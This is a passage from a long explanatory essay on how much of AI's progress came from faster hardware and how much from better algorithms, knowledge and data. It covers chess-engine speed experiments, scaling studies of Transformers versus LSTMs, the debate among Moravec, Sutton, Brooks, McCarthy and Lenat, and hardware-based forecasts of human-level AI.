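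To get these estimates, Hippke let Stockfish play against a copy of itself that had half as much time, then halved the time again, twelve times in all. Some of the results were:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Loss from the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
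| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2860. Stockfish reaches that rating by examining fewer than 100,000 positions per move, while Deep Blue examined over 400,000 times as many.

Doubling a computer's speed adds over 300 points at the bottom of this curve and 14 at the top. Any estimate of hardware's share in chess therefore depends on how fast the computers being compared are.

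The date of 1997 could be off by a few years. Hippke lists a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 that examines 6,200 positions a second. In the 22.5 seconds allowed per move in these estimates, it would examine 140,000 positions and play at a level of about 2977, already above Kasparov. Hippke says the match between speeds and years could be off by "a factor of a few". An old computer would also have had less memory than the one in the experiment.

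Nobody could have written Stockfish 8 in 1997, though, even if a computer of that year could run it. According to Hippke, the developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games. A good home processor of 2021 examines about 560 times as many positions per second as a Pentium III from 1999, so a day of testing in 2021 would have taken a year and a half on the older chip. In swap experiments, such improvements count as software, although the developers needed fast hardware to find them.

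The effect of the opposite swap, running an old program on a new computer, was difficult to measure. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke played Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a then-current version of Stockfish, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. A rating difference cannot be calculated when one side loses every game, so the result showed only that the gap was very large.

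Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish that were closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, the speed of the best processor for under $1,000 rose about eightfold. Running Stockfish 3 eight times as fast made it 189 points stronger. The difference between the two versions is 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences because the program plays only against itself. Hippke therefore concluded that compute explains 30–50% of the progress and algorithms the rest.

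These percentages probably overstate hardware's share. They divide the hardware gain by the difference between the two programs, which leaves the hardware gain out of the total. Another of Hippke's results gives a better comparison. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13, so the new software was worth five doublings of speed. The new hardware added three more, or 38% of the total of eight. All of these games were very fast, at most 30 seconds each, and the result may differ at tournament speed.

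### Estimating the share by regression

Thompson and colleagues used historical records instead of experiments. For chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, they collected the performance of past systems and the computing power each had used. They then fitted a straight line,

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power) + error

where b is the average gain from a tenfold increase in computing power. The statistic R² shows how closely the points follow the line. It is 100% if they all lie on it and 0% if the line predicts no better than the overall average. Thompson and colleagues describe R² as the share of the improvement that computing power explains. Besides the 49% for Go and 88% for chess, it reached 94% for weather forecasts three days ahead.

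However, methods improved along with computing power in chess, as in Go, so the line also includes the gains from better methods. The computing power of chess programs rose by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years, and each tenfold increase came with 242 more rating points, or 34 points a year. The data would look much the same if a tenfold increase added only 93 points, or 13 a year, while better methods steadily added the other 21 points a year. R² would still be 88%, but hardware would have caused less than 40% of the progress.

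The figure of 93 points comes from a test that Thompson and colleagues ran themselves. Instead of comparing levels, they compared the change in performance from one observation to the next with the change in computing power. If better methods add the same amount at every step, that amount goes into the constant a and no longer inflates b. The results were quite different for some fields:

| Field | Gain per tenfold computing power | R² | Gain when comparing changes | R² when comparing changes |
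|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 points | 88% | 93 points | 3% |
| Go | 246 points | 49% | 209 points | 24% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 0.33 °F smaller error | 94% | 0.21 °F smaller error | 37% |
| Oil exploration | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 percentage points | 18% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 7.5 points out of 100 | 95% |

The link with computing power was no longer statistically significant for weather forecasts four to seven days ahead. The protein-folding result is based on five systems, because almost none of about 200 papers reported the computing power used. For oil, only one company, BP, had enough reliable data.

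The second test is strict because it captures only immediate effects, and programmers may need years to make full use of a new computer. Chance also affects small changes more than long trends, which lowers R² even if hardware was important. Hardware's true contribution in chess probably lies between the two estimates.

Thompson and colleagues defend their interpretation with evidence from the fields themselves. Before buying a faster computer, for example, US weather forecasters can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and check whether the forecast improves. Organizations also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster machines, which they would hardly have done if the machines didn't help. This is good evidence that computing power improves results, but it doesn't show how much of the past progress came from hardware and how much from software. Thompson and colleagues also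 count the new algorithms needed to use a faster computer as part of computing power's contribution, so they credit hardware with much of the growth that depended on both.

Their measure of computing power in chess is the number of positions a program examines per second, which rises with more efficient code as well as faster hardware.

### Gains that depend on the scale of training

Machine learning researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much it reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A new method that needs a tenth of the compute counts as a tenfold gain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better training methods had the same effect on language models as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. From 2012 to 2023, the gain was about 22,000-fold, far more than Moore's law provided.

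Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced that gain. They trained small language models, removed one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older kind of network, but the complete modern model was only a 7.9-fold improvement.

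Much larger gains appeared when they compared whole designs at different scales. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and the basis of today's language models, can use all the earlier pieces directly. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

prediction error = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

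where C is the training compute and 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. To reach a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. Restoring the components of early Transformers hardly changed the exponent.

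The other gain that grew with scale came from a new rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. Under a rule from 2020, a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the model about 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. Research published in 2022 found that both should grow about equally, or tenfold each. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge as models grow.

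Extending these curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM:

| Change | Gain at the compute of 2023 | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| New rule for model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law provides in ten years. Most of the progress in algorithms therefore helped only developers who also had much more compute. Likewise, in the SAT experiment, new solvers gained far more than old ones from a new computer.

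A single invention can look like steady progress if its advantage grows with compute. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, the usual method would show algorithms improving throughout those years, even though nobody had invented anything after the switch. Gundlach and colleagues find that one modern type of Transformer gains 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers.

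The fitted curves also suggest that the Transformer would have been of little use in the 1990s. The curves cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, a few times the compute used to train LeNet-5 in 1998, and the LSTM does better below that point. This is a rough extrapolation, since the fits start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, an amount of compute that would have taken LeNet-5's processor over 20 years.

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. In late 2024 the company EXO Labs ran a Transformer with 260,000 weights on a Windows 98 computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II, and it produced more than 35 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. On the same computer, a model with a billion weights, small by current standards, needed almost two minutes for each token. As with Stockfish, the old computer could run a modern program that nobody could have created on it.

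### Replies and the role of data

The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain because the experiments were small. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. A small error in the slopes becomes a large one when extrapolated that far. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% while keeping the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

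Epoch AI also accepts a serious objection to its estimate, raised by Parker Whitfill. The regression assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, but the laboratories with the most compute may also have had the best methods, and the regression cannot separate the two effects. Whitfill calculated that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower.

Scale may matter even more than the experiments suggest. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text, save half of the compute at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. The estimated gain is sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Using the earlier version's figures, Forethought puts the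 efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold, compared with only 155-fold if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. With compute fixed at that level, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments could not measure the effect of better training data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* introduces an essay in which Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that compute does not explain, because much of it comes from data.

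In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this with a swap experiment. They took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using different combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, while the 2025 collection contained pages that programs had selected as the most useful from a much larger part of the web. Because prediction errors on different texts are not comparable, they scored the models on ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions.

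Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Unlike in the SAT experiment, the two changes hardly affected each other's contribution to the score. Adding a fixed amount for the design and another for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. But together the new design and data reduced the compute needed only about 15-fold, judging by the yearly rate that Patel and Han report, rather than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate reductions.

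They caution that careful selection of training text probably matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste. Many changes in model design were meant to make very large training runs possible, and experiments with small models cannot measure that benefit.

OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and by early 2026 a program by Andrej Karpathy matched it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, programming that uses the hardware more efficiently for 2.5 and better data for 8. That would make hardware's share of the reduction 28% on a logarithmic scale. But only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend. The other three are Byrnes's plausible guesses, which multiply to the right total.

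## Whether hardware or ideas drove the recovery

Researchers can separate the effects of hardware and software on a chess program or a logic solver by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones, but nobody can repeat the 1990s with slower computers. Arguments about why AI recovered therefore rely on historical evidence. Several of these arguments predate the recovery, because researchers already disagreed in the 1970s about what the field lacked.

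### The case for raw computing power

In 1976 Moravec compared AI to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flying was possible, but inventors failed as long as their engines were too weak for their weight. With enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and its builder can then improve the shape by experiment. Evolution had also produced intelligence several times, in animals as distantly related as octopuses, crows and dolphins, so Moravec thought it could not be extraordinarily hard to build. He thought AI was held back by a lack of computing power.

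Moravec measured the shortfall in computing power against human vision, which he estimated carries out the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations, such as finding all the edges, on a million-pixel image every second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Researchers therefore looked for shortcuts, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". Moravec also accused the field of snobbery, saying that many of its leaders wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, in which finding the right laws is the real work. He pointed out that rocket engineers had not waited for the universal laws of rocket construction.

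*Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) revived this argument as the "Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing specialized network structures for computer vision, but in early 2021 a simpler system trained with far more compute outperformed them. Albanie spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock and came to accept the theory. Albanie thinks engineers accept it only when larger-scale systems outperform their work in a field they know well, and that this happened to many senior engineers in 2025. Such accounts are good evidence about the fields they come from. But researchers whose hand-designed methods are still ahead have no change of mind to report, so the accounts may make the pattern look more regular than it is.

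### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known version of the argument is a short essay by Richard Sutton, the co-author of the textbook on reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so in a little more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available.
2. Most researchers work as if their computers will stay the same. Almost the only way to improve a program is then to build in what people know about the task.
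3. Built-in knowledge always helps at first. Later, progress levels off, and the added complexity makes it harder for the program to use more computation.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton concludes that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the long run, "and by a large margin". He argues that researchers should build programs that can make discoveries rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered. He calls the lesson bitter because the successful programs use so little of their designers' ideas about how people think. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech recognition group, joked that its systems improved every time he fired a linguist.

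The second step fits the earlier history of AI well. The Stanford study panel report *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (AI100, 2021) describes how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to build general problem solvers in the 1960s and 1970s, and how expert systems full of hand-coded knowledge easily surpassed them in the 1980s. If Moravec is right that the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout those decades, computing power was constant and adding knowledge was the obvious way forward. The match is imperfect because the market for expert systems collapsed in 1987, a few years before Moravec's date for the return of growth.

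Chess supports the lesson less clearly than Sutton suggests. After losing the 1996 match, Deep Blue's team gave chess knowledge priority over speed. Sutton can answer that this was a short-term gain, and that later programs did better by learning chess through self-play. But he sets no end date for "the long run", so whenever a hand-built method is ahead, he can say that a general method will eventually overtake it. This makes the lesson hard to test.

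The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, replied within a week with *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), arguing that human work has moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. People designed convolutional networks around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose a suitable network for each problem, decide how to train it, and collect and label the examples. Brooks considers a labelled training set just as much built-in knowledge as a hand-written program, and calls it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out.

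Handwritten digit recognition provides a partial test. Dan Cireșan's 2010 network had no convolutional layers, yet it made less than half as many errors as LeNet-5 at its best. More computation had replaced the assumption built into those layers, as Sutton would expect. However, Cireșan's group distorted the training images differently for each pass. People therefore still supplied the knowledge that a slanted 4 is a 4, but they did so through the data, which is Brooks's point. This took little work, since a few distortion rules produced millions of examples.

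Brooks also doubted that the growth in computation could continue. Moore's law was slowing, training the largest networks already cost more than a university department could pay, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He was right about universities, but training compute kept growing, mostly because companies spent more. The AI100 panel shared some of these doubts in 2021 and thought deep learning's dominance might be ending, but it has since grown.

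### McCarthy and the missing ideas

John McCarthy held the opposite view for more than thirty years. His opinion in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) was that "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" if only people knew how to program them. He thought that when a program needed a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its designers did not understand the mechanisms that the task required. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level by replacing understanding with computation, and he compared their tournaments to races between fruit flies bred by geneticists.

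In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy argued against Moravec on practical grounds. A slow computer can do whatever a fast one can, only later. By Moravec's figures, fully processing one picture should take 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, on the standard PDP-10, and under nine hours on the newer KL-10. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if brute force could solve vision, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture. McCarthy called the claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known "simply false", but conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in speed.

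The later history of vision suggests why nobody passed this test in 1976. Once trained, AlexNet needs about 1.4 billion operations to classify a photograph. A computer that performs a million operations a second could do that in 23 minutes, if it had room to store 60 million weights. The same computer would need 14,000 years to find those weights by training. McCarthy was therefore right that a slow machine could recognize objects with the right program. Moravec was also right that researchers needed much faster machines, because they eventually found such a program by training.

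Speed also matters when data arrives continuously. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec grants that existing hardware could plausibly be enough for reasoning but calls the idea "preposterous for sensing", because human eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

McCarthy's expectations about Go and chess were partly right. In 2007 he attributed the weakness of Go programs to a missing idea, that of dividing a position into parts, as people do, analysing each part and then considering how the parts interact. Go programs did need a new idea, but it was Monte Carlo tree search, which uses a great deal of computation. For chess, McCarthy predicted programs that would play at human level with far less computation, once people understood the mechanisms better. Such programs exist, including Stockfish 8, but its developers got there largely by testing one small change after another,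 which is closer to Moravec's picture of research than to McCarthy's.

### Lenat and Feigenbaum on missing knowledge

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two leaders of the expert-systems school, thought that both speed and clever reasoning methods were secondary. A program performs a complex task well, according to Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, mainly because of the specific things it knows about that task. Their chief example was Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For one compound, each further kind of knowledge left it with fewer structures to consider:

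| Knowledge available to Dendral | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 |

Getting the same speedup from hardware would require a computer with 43 million processors, which Lenat and Feigenbaum thought somebody might build by 1995. A programmer could already have gotten that speedup in 1965 by consulting a chemist.

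They had a general reason to prefer knowledge. The time a search takes often grows exponentially with the number of steps, and faster hardware only divides that time by a constant. If every step offers ten choices, a computer 1,000 times as fast can search three steps further ahead. If knowledge rules out eight of the ten choices, a program that could search six steps ahead can search about 20 ahead on the same computer.

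Lenat's program Eurisko, which tried to discover new concepts and rules of thumb, ran for several thousand hours of processor time. Lenat had expected time to be the limit, but the program stalled because it knew too little about the world to learn much more. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed to enter about a million units of common knowledge by hand, such as the fact that water flows downhill. They estimated that this would take two centuries of human work and $50 million, spread over about a decade. After that, they expected the program to learn faster by reading.

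Lenat's Cyc project tried to carry out this plan. Twenty years later, McCarthy, who sympathized with its aims, described its collection of facts as "large but spotty". An article in Communications of the ACM goes further, concluding that efforts to encode background knowledge systematically have failed. Speech recognizers and translation programs became useful without hand-encoded knowledge, by learning from recordings and text.

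Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed for exceptions. If a task has a fixed standard, such as beating every human at chess or understanding speech in real time, a large enough speedup "really could solve the problem". Ten years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov and continuous dictation software went on sale. Lenat and Feigenbaum also correctly identified what language programs lacked. To understand "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen", a program has to know about boxes, ink and two kinds of pen. Language models now handle such sentences using knowledge learned from text rather than entered fact by fact.

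### The Fifth Generation project

Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, raised another objection in a 1998 commentary on Moravec's article. He noted that Japan's Fifth Generation project had stressed how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but "not much came out of it". Duch argued that intelligent machines needed a proper structure as well as speed, and that such a structure was fairly easy to find for chess, harder for Go and harder still for everyday thinking.

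Moravec answered that people underestimated how large the shortfall was. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as big as a mouse's, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. He estimated that computers had started with a hundred-millionth of the human brain's computing power. He added that mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were driving across the country by 1998, with computing power still comparable to an insect's.

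This explains why the Fifth Generation machines were not as intelligent as people, but not why extra speed helped them so little when it helped robots so much. A better explanation is that logical inference often leads to an exponential search, in which a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only ten more yes-or-no choices. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had a similar experience with its expert systems. Duch's example is therefore good evidence against the view that speed helps every method, but it does not contradict Sutton's narrower claim, which covers only methods that keep improving with more computation.

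### Probability and shared tests

A third group of explanations concerns how researchers worked. Older expert systems treated facts as either true or false, or gave them confidence scores that their designers had chosen arbitrarily. In the 1980s Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, replaced such scores with Bayesian networks, which record how uncertain facts depend on others and update their probabilities as new evidence arrives.

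Suppose a car has a 10% chance of a dead battery and a 5% chance of an empty tank, and either one stops it from starting. If the car does not start, the probability of a dead battery rises to 69%. If the driver then finds that the tank is empty, the probability of a dead battery falls back to 10%, because the empty tank already explains the failure. Under a simple rule such as "if the car does not start, suspect the battery", the conclusion stays the same even after the driver finds the empty tank.

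Bayesian networks also save memory. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion entries, but a network needs no more than 240 if each fact depends directly on at most three others. Memory prices halved about every 18 months, and at that rate they would have had to fall for 33 years to offset the difference. Bayesian networks save less computing time, because exact calculations on a large network can still take exponentially long. Researchers often approximate these calculations by drawing many random samples, which also requires fast computers.

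Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig featured these methods prominently in their 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which quickly became the standard. In later editions, they describe the years after 1987 as the time when AI adopted the scientific method and researchers began to rely on theorems and careful experiments instead of intuition and toy examples.

The statistician David Donoho, drawing on the linguist Mark Liberman, credits much of machine learning's success to what both call the common task framework. Competitors work on the same task with public training data, and a referee scores their programs on hidden test data. DARPA began to fund speech and language research this way in the 1980s, and the ImageNet competition later applied the framework to vision. DARPA's desert races show how much results can change between two such contests even when processors have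 become only slightly faster.

Other cases fit this explanation badly. Chess programs had tournaments and ratings throughout the 1970s and 1980s, so the arrival of measurement cannot explain their progress in the 1990s. Experiments also require computation, which is the main reason speech researchers valued faster computers. Communications of the ACM notes that processors and storage were rapidly becoming cheaper around 1992, when statistical methods displaced hand-written rules for analysing sentences. Moravec had already called for "a stronger experimental base" in 1976, and thought more computing power was the way to get one.

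### The hardware lottery

IBM's work on speech shows how hard it can be to separate hardware from methods. The company had 100 million words of machine-readable text from legal documents it had transcribed to defend itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 its statistical recognizer worked reliably with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. If a night is ten hours and a sentence lasts five seconds, the program was 7,200 times too slow for live dictation. Improving by 50% a year, single processors became nearly 200 times as fast by 1997, when continuous dictation software went on sale. That leaves a factor of almost 40 for better methods, and probably more, since a mainframe of 1984 was faster than most computers of its time. With only one of these gains, live dictation would have taken much longer to arrive.

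*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by Sara Hooker, then at Google, argues more broadly that an idea can win because it suits the available computers and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had the central methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at running them, and the field turned to other approaches. The networks succeeded once people began running them on graphics processors, which were developed for computer games.

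Several earlier cases fit this pattern. Moravec's mapping program did not suit the Connection Machine, and the best search methods for speech recognition did not suit multicore processors. Google's crude Stupid Backoff rule suited its hardware better because it was easy to divide among many machines.

However, luck with hardware cannot be the whole reason for the success of today's networks. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the older LSTM by the number of operations each used, not by running time, so the Transformer gained no advantage from suiting graphics processors. The Transformer still improved faster than the LSTM as training compute grew. Luck with hardware may nevertheless have decided which designs people developed far enough to compare. Nobody knows how well a neglected method would perform if it had received as much money and attention on a computer built for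 it.

### Checking the predictions

These explanations lead to different expectations about the recovery:

| If the limit was | Success should come | It should come first in | Old methods on new machines should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | when computers get faster | fields that got fast computers early | do much better |
| Ideas | soon after a breakthrough, even on slow computers | fields that had the breakthrough | do little better |
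| Knowledge | after people enter enough facts | narrow specialties | do little better |
| Research methods | after researchers adopt shared tests | fields with an agreed score | do little better |
| The fit between method and machine | at a different time for each method | fields whose methods suit existing processors | do better if they can use what is new |

On timing, the evidence is mixed, because some ideas waited for decades and others succeeded at once:

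| Method | Idea | Success | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax search in chess | 1949 | 1997, Deep Blue | 48 |
| Particle filters | 1970 | 1999, robots locating themselves | 29 |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 2012, AlexNet | 23 |
| Hidden Markov models with beam search | 1976 | 1997, continuous dictation | 21 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | 2008, MoGo's win with a head start | 2 |
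| Viola and Jones's face detector | 2001 | 2001 | 0 |
| Stanley's obstacle test | 2005 | 2005 | 0 |

In the first four cases, researchers had the basic idea long before they had computers that could make full use of it, although they also improved the methods while they waited. In the last three, existing computers were fast enough or nearly so, but the idea was missing. The list is biased toward old ideas that faster computers revived, because nobody keeps a record of ideas from 1970 that still do not work.

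The order in which fields recovered gives some support to the hardware view. Chess programs could run on borrowed supercomputers, and they reached master level in the early 1980s, when most AI programs still had about 1 MIPS. Speech recognition, digit reading and driving followed in the 1990s. But Hanson pointed out to Moravec that many AI researchers had long avoided such fields because they thought processor speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on knowledge, and common sense and open-ended conversation did take about 25 years longer. Lenat and Feigenbaum would have expected that delay, but so would Moravec, because learning the necessary knowledge from text takes far more computation than playing chess.

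How much an old method gains from a new machine depends on the method. Chess 4.5 played much better on a faster computer, while the logic solver without clause learning gained nothing from twenty years of new hardware. Andrej Karpathy's copy of the 1989 digit reader trained far faster than the original but was only slightly more accurate until he gave it more images. A faster computer alone can improve a search program, but it improves a learning program only if somebody also supplies more data or a larger network.

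### What large language models show about the 1990s

Many people now read the success of large language models since 2020 as final proof of Sutton's lesson. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, for example, cites OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successors as evidence that performance follows scale more reliably than clever design. These models do settle one part of the old dispute, because they acquired broad knowledge of the world from text using a general learning method. Lenat and Feigenbaum had believed that people would have to enter such knowledge by hand.

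Training a model as large as GPT-3 was not feasible in the 1990s. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which by the formula for backpropagation took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of June 1993 would have needed more than 160,000 years for that, and the fastest of November 2006 would have needed 36 years. Nobody had yet invented the Transformer, the architecture GPT-3 uses, either.

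But the success of a method that needs a lot of computation does not prove that a method needing little is impossible. McCarthy claimed that a 1970s computer would be intelligent if it ran the right program, which nobody had yet found. Language models do not refute this claim, although it becomes less plausible the longer people search without finding such a program.

These models also don't explain why AI programs improved in the 1990s. Those programs were tiny by comparison, and many of them, including TD-Gammon, relied on knowledge that people had built in. In driving, the change even went against Sutton's lesson, because Pomerleau replaced ALVINN's neural network with RALPH, a simpler program he had designed by hand.

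## Forecasts from hardware trends before 2010

If computing power sets the pace of AI, anyone who knows how fast computers improve can estimate when machines will match people. From the 1970s to the 2000s, several researchers made such forecasts with the same method. They estimated the computing power of a human brain, extended the trend in price-performance, and read off the year in which the two lines cross:

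year = starting year + d × log₂(B / S)

Here B is the speed of the brain, S is the speed that a chosen sum of money buys in the starting year, and d is the doubling time in years.

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, B, so a tenfold error in B moves the date by only 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years if computers double in speed every year. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally.

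### From the retina to the brain

The best-known estimate of B comes from Moravec, who compared robot vision programs with the human eye. The 1998 version has three steps:

1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such million-point images a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1 million × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
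3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the whole brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

The third step is the weakest because it assumes that all brain tissue computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina does. The factor of 100,000 is also imprecise. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full square centimetre, the brain would be only 30,000 times as large.

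Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send out 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. The estimate applies to very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Nobody had written such programs for most of the brain, so the hardware estimate depends on much progress in software.

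The first of Moravec's two checks concerns memory. Useful computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, from machines with a few thousand bytes in the 1940s to supercomputers with a trillion. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain has 100 million megabytes, which fits the same ratio. But the one-byte figure is a guess, and the ratio reflects what computer buyers found convenient.

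The second check is Deep Blue. Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody has measured that fraction. Hsu's figures for the work per position would put the fraction anywhere from about 1/200 to 1/12. Equal play is also weak evidence of how much computing power the human player has, since Stockfish 8 needs far less than Deep Blue to reach Kasparov's level.

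### Sandberg's objection

In the same round of commentaries as Hanson's, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argued that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. He reasoned that the retina is flat and highly specialized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He gave two calculations, only one of which supports this objection.

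The first compares numbers of neurons instead of volumes. The brain has 100 billion to a trillion neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. This ratio is smaller than Moravec's, so it gives a smaller estimate of the brain's computing power, 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg therefore seems to have drawn the wrong conclusion from the comparison.

In the second estimate, Sandberg divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of neurons. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10 billion MIPS, 100 times Moravec's figure.

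Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons. Two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one that is twice as large, so evolution should maximize useful computation per unit of volume. He granted that the retina might do more or less computation for its volume than the rest of the brain. It has to be thin and transparent and vision is vital, so evolution may have packed more computation into it than into other tissue. Alternatively, evolution may have found better solutions for the rest of the brain, which did not have to be transparent. He rejected the count of signals because the same number of signals can produce very different amounts of useful computation.

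Another commentator, Paul Hughes, suggested that structures inside each neuron might also compute, which would raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec had a stronger answer to this objection, which was that his estimate starts from what the retina achieves as a whole, so it already includes anything the structures inside its cells contribute.

### From a brain estimate to a date

Starting from the 500 MIPS of a good AI researcher's computer in 1998, reaching 100 million MIPS takes a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. The table shows the year for this and other brain estimates:

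| Brain estimate in MIPS | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 100 million (Moravec) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 1 billion | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |
| 10 billion (Sandberg) | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

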